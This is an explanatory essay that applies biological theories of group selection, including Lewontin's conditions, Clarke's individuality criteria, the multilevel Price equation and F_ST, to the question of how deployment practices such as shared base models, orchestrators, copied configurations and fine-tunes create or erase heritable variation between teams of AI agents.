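# How deployment practices create or erase variation between teams of AI agents

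## What must differ between teams for selection to act on them?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running code, checking the outcome and trying again. Developers also run agents in teams. Here, a team is a set of agents that work on shared tasks and whose results someone judges together. Companies keep the teams that do well, copy them into other projects and stop using the rest, which looks much like natural selection acting on groups.

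Over the past half-century, biologists and philosophers have worked out the conditions for natural selection between groups. The groups must differ from one another, the differences must affect how the groups fare, and successor groups must inherit the differences. When all these conditions hold, traits can spread through a population of teams without any developer planning them. If any condition fails, teams may still change, but for reasons other than selection between teams. AI teams are an awkward case because a few vendors supply many of their parts, and supply the same parts to everyone.

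### One team and its layers

An engineer at a software company wants to rewrite four modules of a program at the same time, so she asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for four teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents this feature as experimental. The engineer's own session becomes the lead. It breaks the work into tasks, puts them on a shared list and starts four workers, each a separate instance of Claude with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once). Workers claim tasks from the list and write to one another through mailbox files, and the lead combines their output. The lead, list and mailboxes together make up the orchestrator, the part of the software that divides work among agents and routes their messages. The orchestrator is part of the scaffold, which is all the software around the model: prompts, tools, loop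 and limits.

The five agents are very similar. Each worker loads the same project instructions, connections to outside tools and skills as any other session in that project. Skills are portable packages of instructions and code that add an ability. Each worker also runs on the same model as the lead unless someone specifies another.

A team's configuration is everything a person could copy to set the team up again. In Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the customer decides some of it and Anthropic supplies the rest. According to Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the customer chooses a model, writes a system prompt (the standing instructions), and selects tools, tool servers, skills and the other agents to which the agent may delegate. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that users define the task, the tools and the guardrails, while Anthropic runs the agent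 loop, error recovery and orchestration. Anthropic also limits how teams are structured. Its *Multiagent orchestration* allows only one level of delegation and lets a lead list at most 20 different agents as subordinates. Customers can add stored memory, which consists of notes that outlast a session, and several agents can share one store, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

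| Layer | In the coding team | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The trained model on which the five agents run | The vendor trains it for everyone; the customer picks from the vendor's list |
| Fine-tune | None here; elsewhere, a version of the base model with further training for one customer or purpose | The customer, who orders or carries out the training |
| Loop and limits | Code that calls the model, runs tools, handles errors and caps the number of agents | Mostly the vendor, for everyone on the product |
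| Orchestrator | Task list, mailboxes, rules of delegation, worker roles | The vendor writes the machinery; the customer can choose roles and numbers |
| Default settings | For example, how long the model reasons before it acts | The vendor, unless the customer overrides them |
| Instructions | The product's system prompt, project notes, role descriptions | Both |
| Tools and skills | File editing, web search, company databases, in-house procedures | The vendor supplies a standard set; the customer adds to it |
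| Stored memory | Notes from earlier work | The customer's own use fills it |

The split is similar at OpenAI. Its coding tool Codex has three built-in kinds of agent (a general one, a "worker" and an "explorer"), and customers can define others in files. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists a default cap of six open agent threads and one level of delegation. If a customer's file omits an optional setting, such as the model, the agent inherits it from the parent session.

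Customers can change many of these defaults but often don't. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. It then added start-up notices and an on-screen selector so that people would know they could change it back. Anthropic reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that most users kept medium anyway, and it reversed the decision on April 7. For those five weeks, the vendor effectively set the effort level of a typical team. A list of the settings customers can change therefore overstates how much their teams actually differ.

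### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents' and offspring's contributions to later generations are correlated, so fitness is heritable. While all three principles hold, the population will evolve.

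Selection does not require genes. Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would serve as well as Mendelian inheritance, and that replacing "individual" with "population" in the principles gives a description of selection between populations. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. So the fact that AI teams have no DNA, or that there is enough work for all of them, does not rule out selection between them. It also doesn't matter that a manager picks the winners on purpose. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, holds that the contrast between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

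This generality makes it easy to say that selection could act on teams, but each condition has to be checked in each case. Lewontin himself complained that biologists had too much theory about selection above and below the level of the individual and almost no direct evidence for it.

**Variation.** Godfrey-Smith reads the conditions trait by trait, so it is enough to show that two teams differ in a particular trait. One of Anthropic's examples of editing an agent adds the sentence "Always write tests" to a coding assistant's prompt. Two teams with the same model, tools and orchestrator vary in a trait if only one of them has that sentence.

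**Effect on fitness.** The sentence must then change the odds that a company keeps or copies the team. It may do so if tests catch faults before customers do, but it will not if managers look only at the monthly bill and tests barely change it. In Codex, for example, users can give their agents display nicknames, such as Atlas or Echo, which have no effect on the work. Nicknames can differ between teams, and anyone who copies the files copies the nicknames too, but a company has no reason to keep a team because of them.

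**Inheritance** requires a successor to resemble the team it was copied from. Godfrey-Smith specifies that parent and offspring must be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. A copied team may share all of its model's weights with the original, but this doesn't count as inheritance if every other team on the market has the same weights. The biologist John Endler, whose version of the conditions Godfrey-Smith quotes, also requires the link between parent and offspring to be at least partly independent of a common environment. A vendor's default is a common environment, and it makes a successor as similar to a stranger's team as to the original. The sentence about tests can be inherited because it is copied with the prompt.

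Godfrey-Smith also corrects Lewontin's claim that fitness itself must be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects fitness. Similarly, if companies copy test-writing teams more often this year, the instruction to write tests will become more common even if companies stop caring about tests next year. Selection between teams therefore needs a heritable trait that affects how often teams are copied at the time, even if that effect does not last.

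### What survives and what reproduces

When the engineer closes the session, Claude Code deletes the file that records which five agents were on the team, and there is no way to carry the team over into another session. The project instructions, the skills and the reusable definitions of roles such as "security reviewer" survive, and they can be used to build such a team again.

In Anthropic's hosted service, a configuration has an identifier and a version number, and every edit that changes it produces a new version. The customer can start any number of sessions from a configuration. The customer can also permanently archive it, after which running sessions continue but no new ones can start.

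Defining a team by its configuration gives the biological terms workable meanings. A company *keeps* a team when it continues to start work from that team's configuration. Someone *copies* a team by using its configuration to set up another team elsewhere. A company *retires* a team when it archives the configuration or, probably more often, just stops using it.

If a company runs one configuration in a thousand sessions, it is unclear whether those are a thousand teams or one large team. The philosopher Ellen Clarke describes the same problem with aphids in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013). Female aphids clone themselves all summer and reproduce sexually once, at the end of the season. Daniel Janzen had argued that all the insects cloned over a summer are a single individual in scattered pieces, so making a second aphid is no different from growing one aphid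 to twice the size. On a rival view, each insect that develops from a single cell counts separately. The choice affects predictions, because someone who counts only whole clonal groups will miss a mutation that is spreading among the insects inside one.

According to Clarke's earlier *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (2010), selection needs objects separate enough that they can be "differentially deleted or copied". A thousand sessions of one configuration more or less fail this test, since a single archive command ends them all. A copy in another company's account passes, because its new owner can edit, keep or retire it whatever happens to the original. It therefore makes sense to count extra sessions as growth and a separately controlled configuration as offspring. Sessions that build up their own memories, from which someone can later copy, will make this distinction less clear.

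Selection among teams requires copying as well as keeping some and retiring others. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he treats such culling as only a part of natural selection. A company that tries ten configurations and retires the worst five has only culled. It has fewer kinds of team than before and has made no new teams from the good ones. Some biologists measure fitness by persistence, as the expected time to extinction. By that measure, a configuration that one firm runs unchanged for years is very fit, even though it doesn't spread to other firms.

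The speed of copying matters as well as the number of copies. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one unit of time and type B after two. Type A therefore multiplies by 2 per unit of time, and type B by √2, or about 1.41. If the unit is a month and we start with one configuration of each type, after six months there are 64 of A and 8 of B, even though every configuration that split left exactly two successors. A team that is quick to install can therefore displace an equally good team that takes longer to set up.

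### Why harmony inside a team is not enough

Clarke argues that working well together does not make a team a unit of selection. The argument starts from biologists' disagreement about what an organism is, on which they have at least fifteen rival accounts. One popular account requires a bottleneck, a stage at which the whole organism is a single cell. Another requires a germ line, a separate set of cells that alone produce offspring. Clarke noticed that both limit selection between the cells within a body. A body that grows from one cell consists of nearly identical cells, so selection has few differences to act on. A mutation in a body cell outside the germ line cannot reach the next generation, so any advantage it gains is lost when the body dies.

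Selection among the parts is a threat because it spoils inheritance at the level of the whole. Suppose that every aphid in a clone carries gene variant A1 in spring, and that by autumn a mutant, A2, has out-reproduced it, so that 80% carry A2. The clones of the following year descend from that autumn population and will not resemble the clone of the spring before. A team could go the same way. If the orchestrator kept rewriting its workers' prompts to match whichever worker closed the most tasks, the team that a second company copied in December might have little in common with the team that earned its reputation in June. (The Price equation, the standard accounting for selection at two levels, enters this loss as a separate term.)

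Clarke calls anything that "inhibits the capacity of an object to undergo within-object selection" a *policing mechanism*. Examples include bottlenecks, germ lines, immune systems that destroy mutant cells, and worker bees that police one another. Before Clarke, several biologists had defined the organism solely by the suppression of conflict among its parts.

Clarke's counterexample is a human muscle cell. Its organelles and genes work together without conflict, and it has many policing mechanisms. Yet population biologists don't need to count muscle cells to understand human evolution, because the body has suppressed the cells' ability to take part in selection. A whole can therefore have fully cooperative parts and still be, for the purposes of evolution, only a part of something else. Clarke concludes that ending selection at the lower level is never sufficient on its own, because the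 higher-level objects must still vary in heritable ways that affect their fitness.

The muscle cell lacks a *demarcation mechanism*, Clarke's term for anything that "increases or maintains the capacity of an object to undergo between-object selection". Sexual reproduction is one, since it makes offspring that differ from each other and from their parents. A cell wall is another, because it keeps the contents of different cells from mixing. Hostility between neighbouring insect colonies may have the same effect by discouraging migration. Clarke defines an individual as anything that has both kinds of mechanism.

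Not everyone accepts the second requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* contrasts Clarke with David Queller and Joan Strassmann, who define an organism by high cooperation and low conflict among its parts, without comparing it to other organisms. Their definition may be better for judging whether a team functions as a unit. But it cannot be used to tell whether selection will favour one team over another, because a team's levels of cooperation and conflict would be the same however closely its rivals resembled it.

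The muscle cell has a close counterpart in software. Anthropic's hosted service lets a lead agent list itself among the agents it can delegate to, so that its workers are copies of it. If the coding team is built that way, its five agents share a model, a prompt and a set of tools. Selection then has almost nothing to act on inside the team, and policing is about as complete as it can be. If a thousand companies run this same team, replacing any hundred of the teams with copies of any other hundred leaves the population unchanged. The teams will still get different results, because tasks differ and a model's output varies from run to run, and some companies will drop a team that was merely unlucky. But the successor of a lucky team will be no more like it than like any other team. Any remaining selection acts elsewhere, perhaps between the products of rival vendors, just as selection on humans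 acts between people and not between the muscle cells of one arm.

Installing the same good agent everywhere removes the differences that selection could act on, both within each team and between teams. Either effect can occur without the other. If a hundred companies each ran five identical agents but each wrote a different prompt, all the variation would lie between teams. If every company instead ran the same lead, reviewer and test writer, the agents within each team would differ a great deal, but the teams would be identical. Those internal differences need not produce selection within the team, as long as nobody adds reviewers at the expense of test writers because the reviewers did better. Godfrey-Smith has made a similar point about cells in an embryo, arguing that whether a cell ends up in the germ line depends more on its location than on its own qualities.

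Teams that all use the same model may still differ in ways that selection can act on. Clarke lists several ways to change how much selection a collection can undergo: altering its genetic variation, how much that variation affects fitness, how faithfully offspring inherit it, or variation that is heritable but not genetic. Aphids have this last kind of variation. They carry strains of a bacterium, *Buchnera*, that affect how many young they produce, and they pass these bacteria on to their young, so genetically identical aphids can still differ in ways that selection can act on. Stored memory could be a similar source of variation between teams. Two teams with identical weights and prompts may have accumulated different notes, and if a copy of the team includes the notes, the difference is heritable.

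All of this comes in degrees. Clarke imagines a mutation that makes some free-living cells slightly sticky. The cells begin to clump, and a little of the capacity for selection shifts from cells to clumps, without anything as elaborate as a germ line. (Clarke leaves open whether such mechanisms must be inside the individual, and for AI teams, developers control most of them.) A deployment practice can likewise shift the capacity for selection toward or away from teams, by a little or a lot. Supplying one base model to all customers, training a fine-tune for one of them, pooling memory and copying a successful configuration each matter here according to how much they raise or lower the heritable differences between teams. These are the differences that influence which teams companies keep, copy and retire, and that a successor takes from its own parent team more than from teams at large.

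## How is variation between teams measured?

Suppose sixteen agents work in four teams of four, and half of them carry some trait, such as an instruction to write tests before handing over code. The eight carriers could fill two of the teams, or each team could have two carriers. The overall share of carriers is 0.50 either way. But a company that keeps and copies its best teams can change that share only if the teams differ, so we also need to know how much of the variation lies between teams.

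### Splitting the variance

Give each agent a score of 1 if it carries the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Here the mean is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.25. It always splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-team variance + within-team variance

Between-team variance is the variance of the teams' averages. Within-team variance is the variance among the agents of a single team, averaged over all the teams. If teams differ in size, larger teams count for more. When the carriers fill two teams, the team averages are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the total variance of 0.25 is all between teams. When carriers make up half of every team, the averages are all 0.5, and the variance is all within teams. If the teams have 4, 3, 1 and 0 carriers, about 0.16 of the variance is between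 teams and 0.09 is within them.

The split applies to one trait at a time. Two teams can differ completely in whether they write tests yet run the same base model, so no single number measures how different they are.

### The multilevel Price equation

George Price published a general equation for evolutionary change in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). W. D. Hamilton used it in 1975 to separate selection between groups from selection within them, and the philosopher Samir Okasha examined its uses and limits in the book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). For teams of equal size, it reads:

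w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covₖ(w, z)] + E[w δ]

- z is an agent's score for the trait, z̄ is the average score of all agents (the overall share of carriers), and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- w is an agent's fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness of all agents.
- Z is a team's average score, and W is the average fitness of its agents.
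- Cov(W, Z) is the covariance of W and Z across teams: the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if teams with more carriers do better.
- Covₖ(w, z) is the same quantity among the agents inside team k, and E stands for an average, here over all teams.
- δ is the difference between the average score of an agent's copies and the agent's own score. The last term averages w times δ over all agents, and it is zero if copying is perfect.

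The slides for Okasha's Lakatos Award lecture (LSE, 2010) show only the two selection terms, a group component and an individual component. They omit the last term, which matters whenever copies are imperfect.

If someone counts only whole teams, the last two terms merge into a single overall difference between a team and its successors. In Clarke's aphid clone, that difference would be −0.8 for the share of gene variant A1, even if each insect passed on its genes perfectly. Clarke warns in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* that a biologist who ignores such losses will overestimate how much evolution to expect from selection between clones.

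### A worked example

Let a team's fitness be W = 1 + 0.5Z. Agents then leave an average of 1.5 copies each in an all-carrier team and one copy each in a team without carriers. If there is no selection inside teams and copying is perfect, only Cov(W, Z) remains. Because W rises by 0.5 for each unit of Z, this covariance is 0.5 times the between-team variance.

With two all-carrier teams and two teams without carriers, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Average fitness is 1.25, so Δz̄ is 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.10, and selection raises the overall share from 0.50 to 0.60. Counting the copies gives the same share, since the eight carriers leave 12 copies and the eight non-carriers leave 8, and 12 / 20 = 0.60.

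If half the agents in every team have the trait, every team has a fitness of 1.25, so the covariance is zero and the share stays at 0.50. The trait is as useful and as common as before, but no team has more of it than another.

### Mixing and imperfect inheritance

Now suppose that, before selection, someone replaces a fraction m of each team with agents from a common pool that has the same proportion of carriers as the population. This changes a team's average from Z to (1 − m)Z + m z̄, where z̄ is the overall average. The team's distance from the overall average is therefore multiplied by 1 − m. Because variance is the average of squared distances, between-team variance is multiplied by (1 − m)².

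With m = 0.5, each team gives up two of its agents and receives one carrier and one non-carrier. The all-carrier teams now have three carriers each, and the teams that had none have one each. Between-team variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the gain from selection falls from 0.10 to 0.025. Replacing half of the agents removes three quarters of the gain because mixing makes the teams' fitness more alike and leaves the successful teams with fewer carriers to pass on.

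Even a low mixing rate can remove most of the variation between teams if it continues. If m is 0.1 in every round and nothing creates new differences, only about 12% of the original between-team variance remains after ten rounds. Biological barriers can prevent this loss. Clarke describes *Botryllus schlosseri*, a colonial sea animal that spreads over rocks. When two colonies meet, they may fuse and share a circulatory system, or an immune reaction may destroy the connecting blood vessels and leave scar tissue between them. In this model, rejection keeps m at zero.

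The formula assumes that each team's replacements match the pool's average exactly, but random draws vary. Across many teams that started as all carriers or no carriers, drawing two replacements at random for each team of four would add about 0.03 to the remaining variance of 0.0625. Chance may account for more of the difference between teams when the teams are smaller.

Imperfect inheritance also reduces the gain. If team heritability is 0.5 in the example with unmixed teams, a successor keeps, on average, half of its parent's distance from the overall average. Successors of all-carrier teams then average a carrier share of 0.75, and successors of teams without carriers average 0.25. The all-carrier teams leave three successors for every two that the others leave, so the new overall share is (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.55. The gain is 0.05 instead of 0.10. In the Price equation, selection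 still contributes 0.10, but the inheritance term subtracts 0.05.

This calculation assumes that successor teams fall back toward the average from before selection. That would happen if whoever set them up filled half of each team from a vendor's unchanged defaults. If that half came from the surviving teams instead, carriers would make up 60% of the additions and the overall share would stay at 0.60. But the successor teams would still be more alike than their parents were, so the next round of selection would achieve less.

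### F_ST and the island model

Geneticists often report between-team variance as a fraction of the total, which they write as F_ST:

F_ST = between-group variance / total variance

Sewall Wright introduced the fixation index, F_ST, to measure how far subpopulations depart from what random mating across the whole population would produce. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, compare it to R², the share of variance that a statistical model explains. A value near 0 means a single group is about as varied as the whole population, and a value near 1 means each group is nearly uniform and almost all the variance is between groups.

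F_ST becomes especially useful when selection inside teams works against selection between them. Test-writing might help a team but slow down the agents that do it, and a manager might add copies of whichever agents close the most tasks. In the additive model that Beheim and Bell review, each carrier pays a fitness cost c, and every member of a group, carriers included, gains b times the group's share of carriers. The between-team term of the Price equation is then (b − c) times the between-team variance, and the within-team term is −c times the within-team variance. Their sum is positive, and the trait spreads, when

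F_ST > c / b

The table applies this form of Hamilton's result to the four teams. Team fitness is 1 + 0.5Z in the last two columns. In the final column, the trait also lowers its carriers' fitness by 0.1 (with b = 0.6), so it spreads only if F_ST is above about 0.17.

| Carriers in the four teams | Between-team variance | Within-team variance | F_ST | Change in share if carrying is free | Change in share if carrying costs 0.1 |
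|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.156 | 0.094 | 0.625 | +0.063 | +0.055 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | +0.025 | +0.01 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |

Mixing agents between teams can slow or even reverse selection for a trait that helps teams but puts its carriers at a disadvantage within them. If teams start fully separate, a mixing rate of 0.5 leaves an F_ST of 0.25, and the trait still spreads. At a rate of 0.6, F_ST is 0.16 and the trait starts to decline, although teams with more carriers still do better than teams with fewer.

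F_ST does not measure how fast selection changes the overall share of carriers, because it is a ratio. It can be very high even when nearly all teams are identical. If one team in a hundred consists entirely of carriers and the rest have none, F_ST is 1, but the between-team variance is only about 0.01, and the first round of selection raises the overall share by about 0.005.

Wright also worked out what F_ST to expect when migration steadily mixes groups while chance pulls them apart. In his island model, each island has N individuals, and in each generation a fraction m of them are migrants from a common pool. Consider a version for agents, which carry one copy of each trait. Let F be the probability that two agents in a team owe their trait to the same ancestor inside the team. Neither agent can be a migrant, which has probability (1 − m)². If neither is, there is a chance of 1/N that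 they are copies of the same agent in the previous generation. If they are copies of two different agents, the chance that those agents shared an ancestor is again F. So the value in the next generation is

F′ = (1 − m)² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) F]

When F stops changing and m is small, this gives approximately

F_ST ≈ 1 / (1 + 2Nm)

For organisms with two copies of each gene, 4Nm replaces 2Nm. The product Nm is the number of migrants that a group receives per generation. Groups of 100 with 1% migrants and groups of 1,000 with 0.1% migrants each receive one, so both have an expected F_ST of about one third. The larger groups stay this different from each other only at the lower migration rate, because chance changes them more slowly.

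The island model assumes that there are many islands of the same constant size, that migrants are equally likely to come from any of them, that selection does not affect the trait, that mutation is negligible, and that the population has had time to reach equilibrium. Companies that run AI teams break most of these conditions, so the island formula would be a poor way to estimate their mixing rate from a measured F_ST. The most important difference may be that software can copy a whole team exactly, without the random losses that make islands diverge. The 1/N term then disappears, and any steady mixing eventually brings F_ST to zero unless something else creates new differences.

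### One parent or a mixed pool

The way new teams are formed matters as much as how much existing teams mix. After selection in the worked example, 60% of agents are carriers. If each new team is a copy of a single parent team, 60% of teams consist entirely of carriers, the rest have none, and the between-team variance is 0.24. If new teams of four are instead drawn at random from a large pool of all the agents, the expected between-team variance is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. With teams of 20, it would be 0.012. The overall share of carriers is 60% in every case, but the next round of selection would raise it by about 9 percentage points if teams were copied from single parents and about 2 if they were drawn at random in fours.

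Biologists call repeated pooling and redrawing trait-group selection. According to *The role of the ecological scaffold* (2023), it pushes the variance between groups toward zero, apart from chance differences, and so cannot support strong altruism, a trait that lowers its bearer's own fitness even after counting the bearer's share of the benefit. Teams of n agents drawn at random have an expected F_ST of 1/n, so under the F_ST rule the trait spreads only if b/n exceeds c. But b/n is the carrier's share of the benefit from its own contribution, so a trait that meets this condition is not strongly altruistic. When each new team is founded from a single uniform parent team, F_ST stays at 1 and the trait spreads if b exceeds c.

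Founding each team from a single agent can even create differences between teams. Suppose half the agents in every team are carriers, and someone starts each new team by copying one agent four times. About half of the new teams will consist entirely of carriers and the rest will have none, so all of the variance will be between teams rather than within them. Inheritance is poor at first, because none of the new teams resembles its parent team. But the new teams are uniform, so their own successors will resemble them.

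In the same paper's simulations of microbes, chance had a similar effect in small groups. A mutant that produced a shared benefit but took up nutrients 2% more slowly than its rivals took over a group in about 0.004% of runs when nutrients were fairly plentiful. When the supply was ten times smaller, groups of the original type shrank to about 16 cells, and the mutant took over in 4.4% of runs. Groups therefore tended to consist entirely of one type or the other before any selection between groups took place. Many small, separate teams of AI agents could come to differ in the same way if their agents change at random.

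For AI teams, copying one team's whole configuration is single-parent founding, while assembling a team from the most popular parts in a shared library is closer to drawing from a mixed pool. Which method customers use is a separate question.

### Differences between human groups

In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009), Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used F_ST to test whether selection between human groups has more cultural or genetic variation to act on. They calculated cultural F_ST from the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes and beliefs in many countries. Between neighbouring countries, cultural F_ST was roughly ten times as large as genetic F_ST.

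Handley and Mathew (2020) found a similar gap in smaller societies when they asked herders in northern Kenya about 49 social norms (*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*). Cultural F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between pairs of ethnic groups, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or between territorial sections of one ethnic group. They also cite an analysis of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002. By the additive rule, a trait that harms the individual would need a benefit 500 times as large as that harm to spread at an F_ST of 0.002, but only about 5 to 11 times as large at the values between the Kenyan ethnic groups.

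The usual explanation is that migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt the customs of the group they join. The same distinction applies to AI teams. If a company replaces every agent in a team with a new instance from a vendor, the mixing rate for the base model may be 1, but the rate for the team's instructions is zero if the new agents load them.

F_ST can be high even when no real boundary separates the groups. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, point out that culture may change gradually across a region, so that samples from two distant places look like separate groups. This concern applies to Handley and Mathew's data, in which the correlation between F_ST and geographic distance was 0.93. In their regression, F_ST predicted which outsiders people thought they should help and distance did not, but it is difficult to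 separate the effects of two variables that are so closely related. Teams of AI agents could also vary gradually. If prompts get steadily longer as companies grow, sorting teams into "small business" and "enterprise" will produce a substantial F_ST even if there is no natural dividing line between the two.

Beheim and Bell add that F_ST can mislead when benefits are not additive. The rule F_ST > c / b assumes that each additional carrier adds the same benefit. In some situations a group does best with a mixture, and greater differences between groups can then hold back a trait that benefits them. Suppose the trait is being a reviewer, and a team of four needs two reviewers and two programmers. If two teams are all reviewers and two are all programmers, F_ST is 1, but all four teams may do equally badly, in which case selection between them cannot favour either role. The useful trait here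 is the mix of roles, which only a whole team can have.

### Counting agents or counting teams

So far, a team's fitness has been the average number of copies its agents leave. In 1988, the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler pointed out that writers on group selection use two measures of fitness. Under the measure used so far, which they called multilevel selection 1, a group is fit if its members leave many offspring, wherever those offspring end up. Under multilevel selection 2, a group is fit if it leaves many offspring groups.

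The measures agree in the worked example because every team has four agents and teams are only copied whole. They can disagree when agents are also copied individually. In a hypothetical case, all four agents in team A are carriers and none of the four in team B are. Other companies make 12 copies of A's agents, one at a time, to fill gaps in their own teams, but nobody copies A as a whole. Two companies copy all of B, which makes eight new agents. Carriers make up 60% of the 20 new agents, compared with 50% of the original ones, so the trait spreads when measured by agents but disappears when measured by teams, because neither of the two successor teams has it.

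Neither count is mistaken, but each suits a different question. Counting agents shows which instructions will become common among agents. To find out which kinds of team will become common, one has to count successor teams, as experimenters do when they breed from whole groups of organisms. Counting successor teams is also the only option for traits that no single agent has, such as the mix of roles or the orchestrator's limit on delegation. The Price equation then becomes shorter. W is the number of successor teams that a team leaves, Z is any measurable property of the team, and everything that happens inside teams goes into the difference between parent and successor:

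W̄ ΔZ̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[W D]

Here W̄ and Z̄ are averages over teams, and D is the average value of Z among a team's successors minus the team's own value.

This is the count that fits the terms *keep*, *copy* and *retire* as applied to configurations. It also makes selection between teams harder to find, because a team whose prompts and skills are widely used can still have no successors.

### The Price partition and contextual analysis

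Biologists who count copies of agents also disagree about how much of a change to credit to group selection. The between-team term of the Price equation, the obvious measure, can be positive even when team membership makes no difference.

Suppose that in the population with 3, 3, 1 and 1 carriers, each carrier leaves 1.5 copies and each non-carrier leaves one, whoever their teammates are. The share of carriers rises by 0.10. The Price equation attributes 0.025 of this to differences between teams, because teams with more carriers have higher average fitness, but those teams do better only because carriers do better. Okasha calls this a *cross-level by-product*, a link between character and fitness at one level that is a side effect of selection at the level below. According to *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a review of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem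 goes back to an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober and was a reason to consider another method, contextual analysis.

Contextual analysis uses multiple regression to explain each agent's fitness by its own trait and its team's average together:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + error

The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of an agent's own trait among agents in similar teams. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of being in a team with more carriers, among agents with the same trait. There is group selection if β₂ is not zero. In the example above, β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 0, so contextual analysis finds no group selection.

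Contextual analysis can also give an awkward result. Suppose a company fixes every team at four agents, and each round a manager replaces some agents with copies of stronger agents in the same team. An agent's fitness is 1 + 0.5(z − Z), so it depends on how the agent's trait value, z, compares with its team's average, Z. Every team then has an average fitness of exactly 1, and the Price equation gives no selection between teams. But a carrier of the trait does worse when its teammates are carriers too, so β₂, the coefficient on the team average, is −0.5, and contextual analysis indicates group selection even though no team does better than any other. Biologists call this arrangement soft selection.

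Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, shows that the Price equation and contextual analysis have different implications for what counts as group selection. In the 2006 book, Okasha generally prefers contextual analysis for identifying causes, but favors the Price equation for soft selection. Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, also treat the two methods as inconsistent. Both methods give the same total change, and the dispute is about its causes, which a statistical formula cannot identify by itself. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the Price equation's terms have a causal meaning only with added assumptions about what causes what.

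In AI teams, the effect of an agent's own behavior is hardest to separate from the effect of its teammates' behavior when between-team variance is greatest. If every agent in two teams writes tests and no agent in two other teams does, each agent's score equals its team's average, and no regression can separate the effect of writing tests (β₁) from the effect of having teammates that write them (β₂). Records of these teams would show that the test-writing teams do better, but not which effect is responsible. A developer could find out by moving some of the test-writing agents into the other teams and comparing how they do there.

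## Do base models and bespoke fine-tunes make teams differ?

In the worked examples, the trait was an instruction, which any company can write for itself. Few companies can train a base model, so thousands of teams can end up with the same weights. A company that wants its teams to run on different weights can pick a less common base model or fine-tune its own version of one.

### How a fine-tune changes a model

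A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts together with the answers the model should give, then trains the model further, adjusting its weights to bring its answers closer to the examples. OpenAI reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100 examples. A developer can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a model can be several fine-tunes removed from its base model.

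Adjusting all the weights produces a new model as large as the old one. An adapter is cheaper, because it leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the best-known kind, the model replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so their product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training changes only B and A, so a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests. Two customers' agents may share more than 99% of their weights and still behave differently. An adapter is a set of corrections to one particular base model, so it is useless with any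 other.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's traits unintentionally. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when the information company Thomson Reuters tried LoRA, its models got better at the tasks they were trained for and worse at others. Anyone who copied such a fine-tune would get both the improvements and the losses.

Copying a fine-tune means copying a file, so the successor has exactly the same weights as the original. Unlike the weights of a shared base model, the changes made by a fine-tune count as inheritance, because only the original team's descendants have them. Team heritability can be close to 1 for the traits the fine-tune affects, provided that the base model stays in service and the rest of the team's configuration is copied too.

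Who can copy a fine-tune depends on who holds its weights. OpenAI keeps its customers' fine-tunes on its own servers, so a customer can use one in any number of its own teams but cannot give the file to another firm. This preserves differences between companies, because rivals cannot obtain the fine-tune, but it also limits how far a successful one can spread. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, holds the file itself and can give it to anyone.

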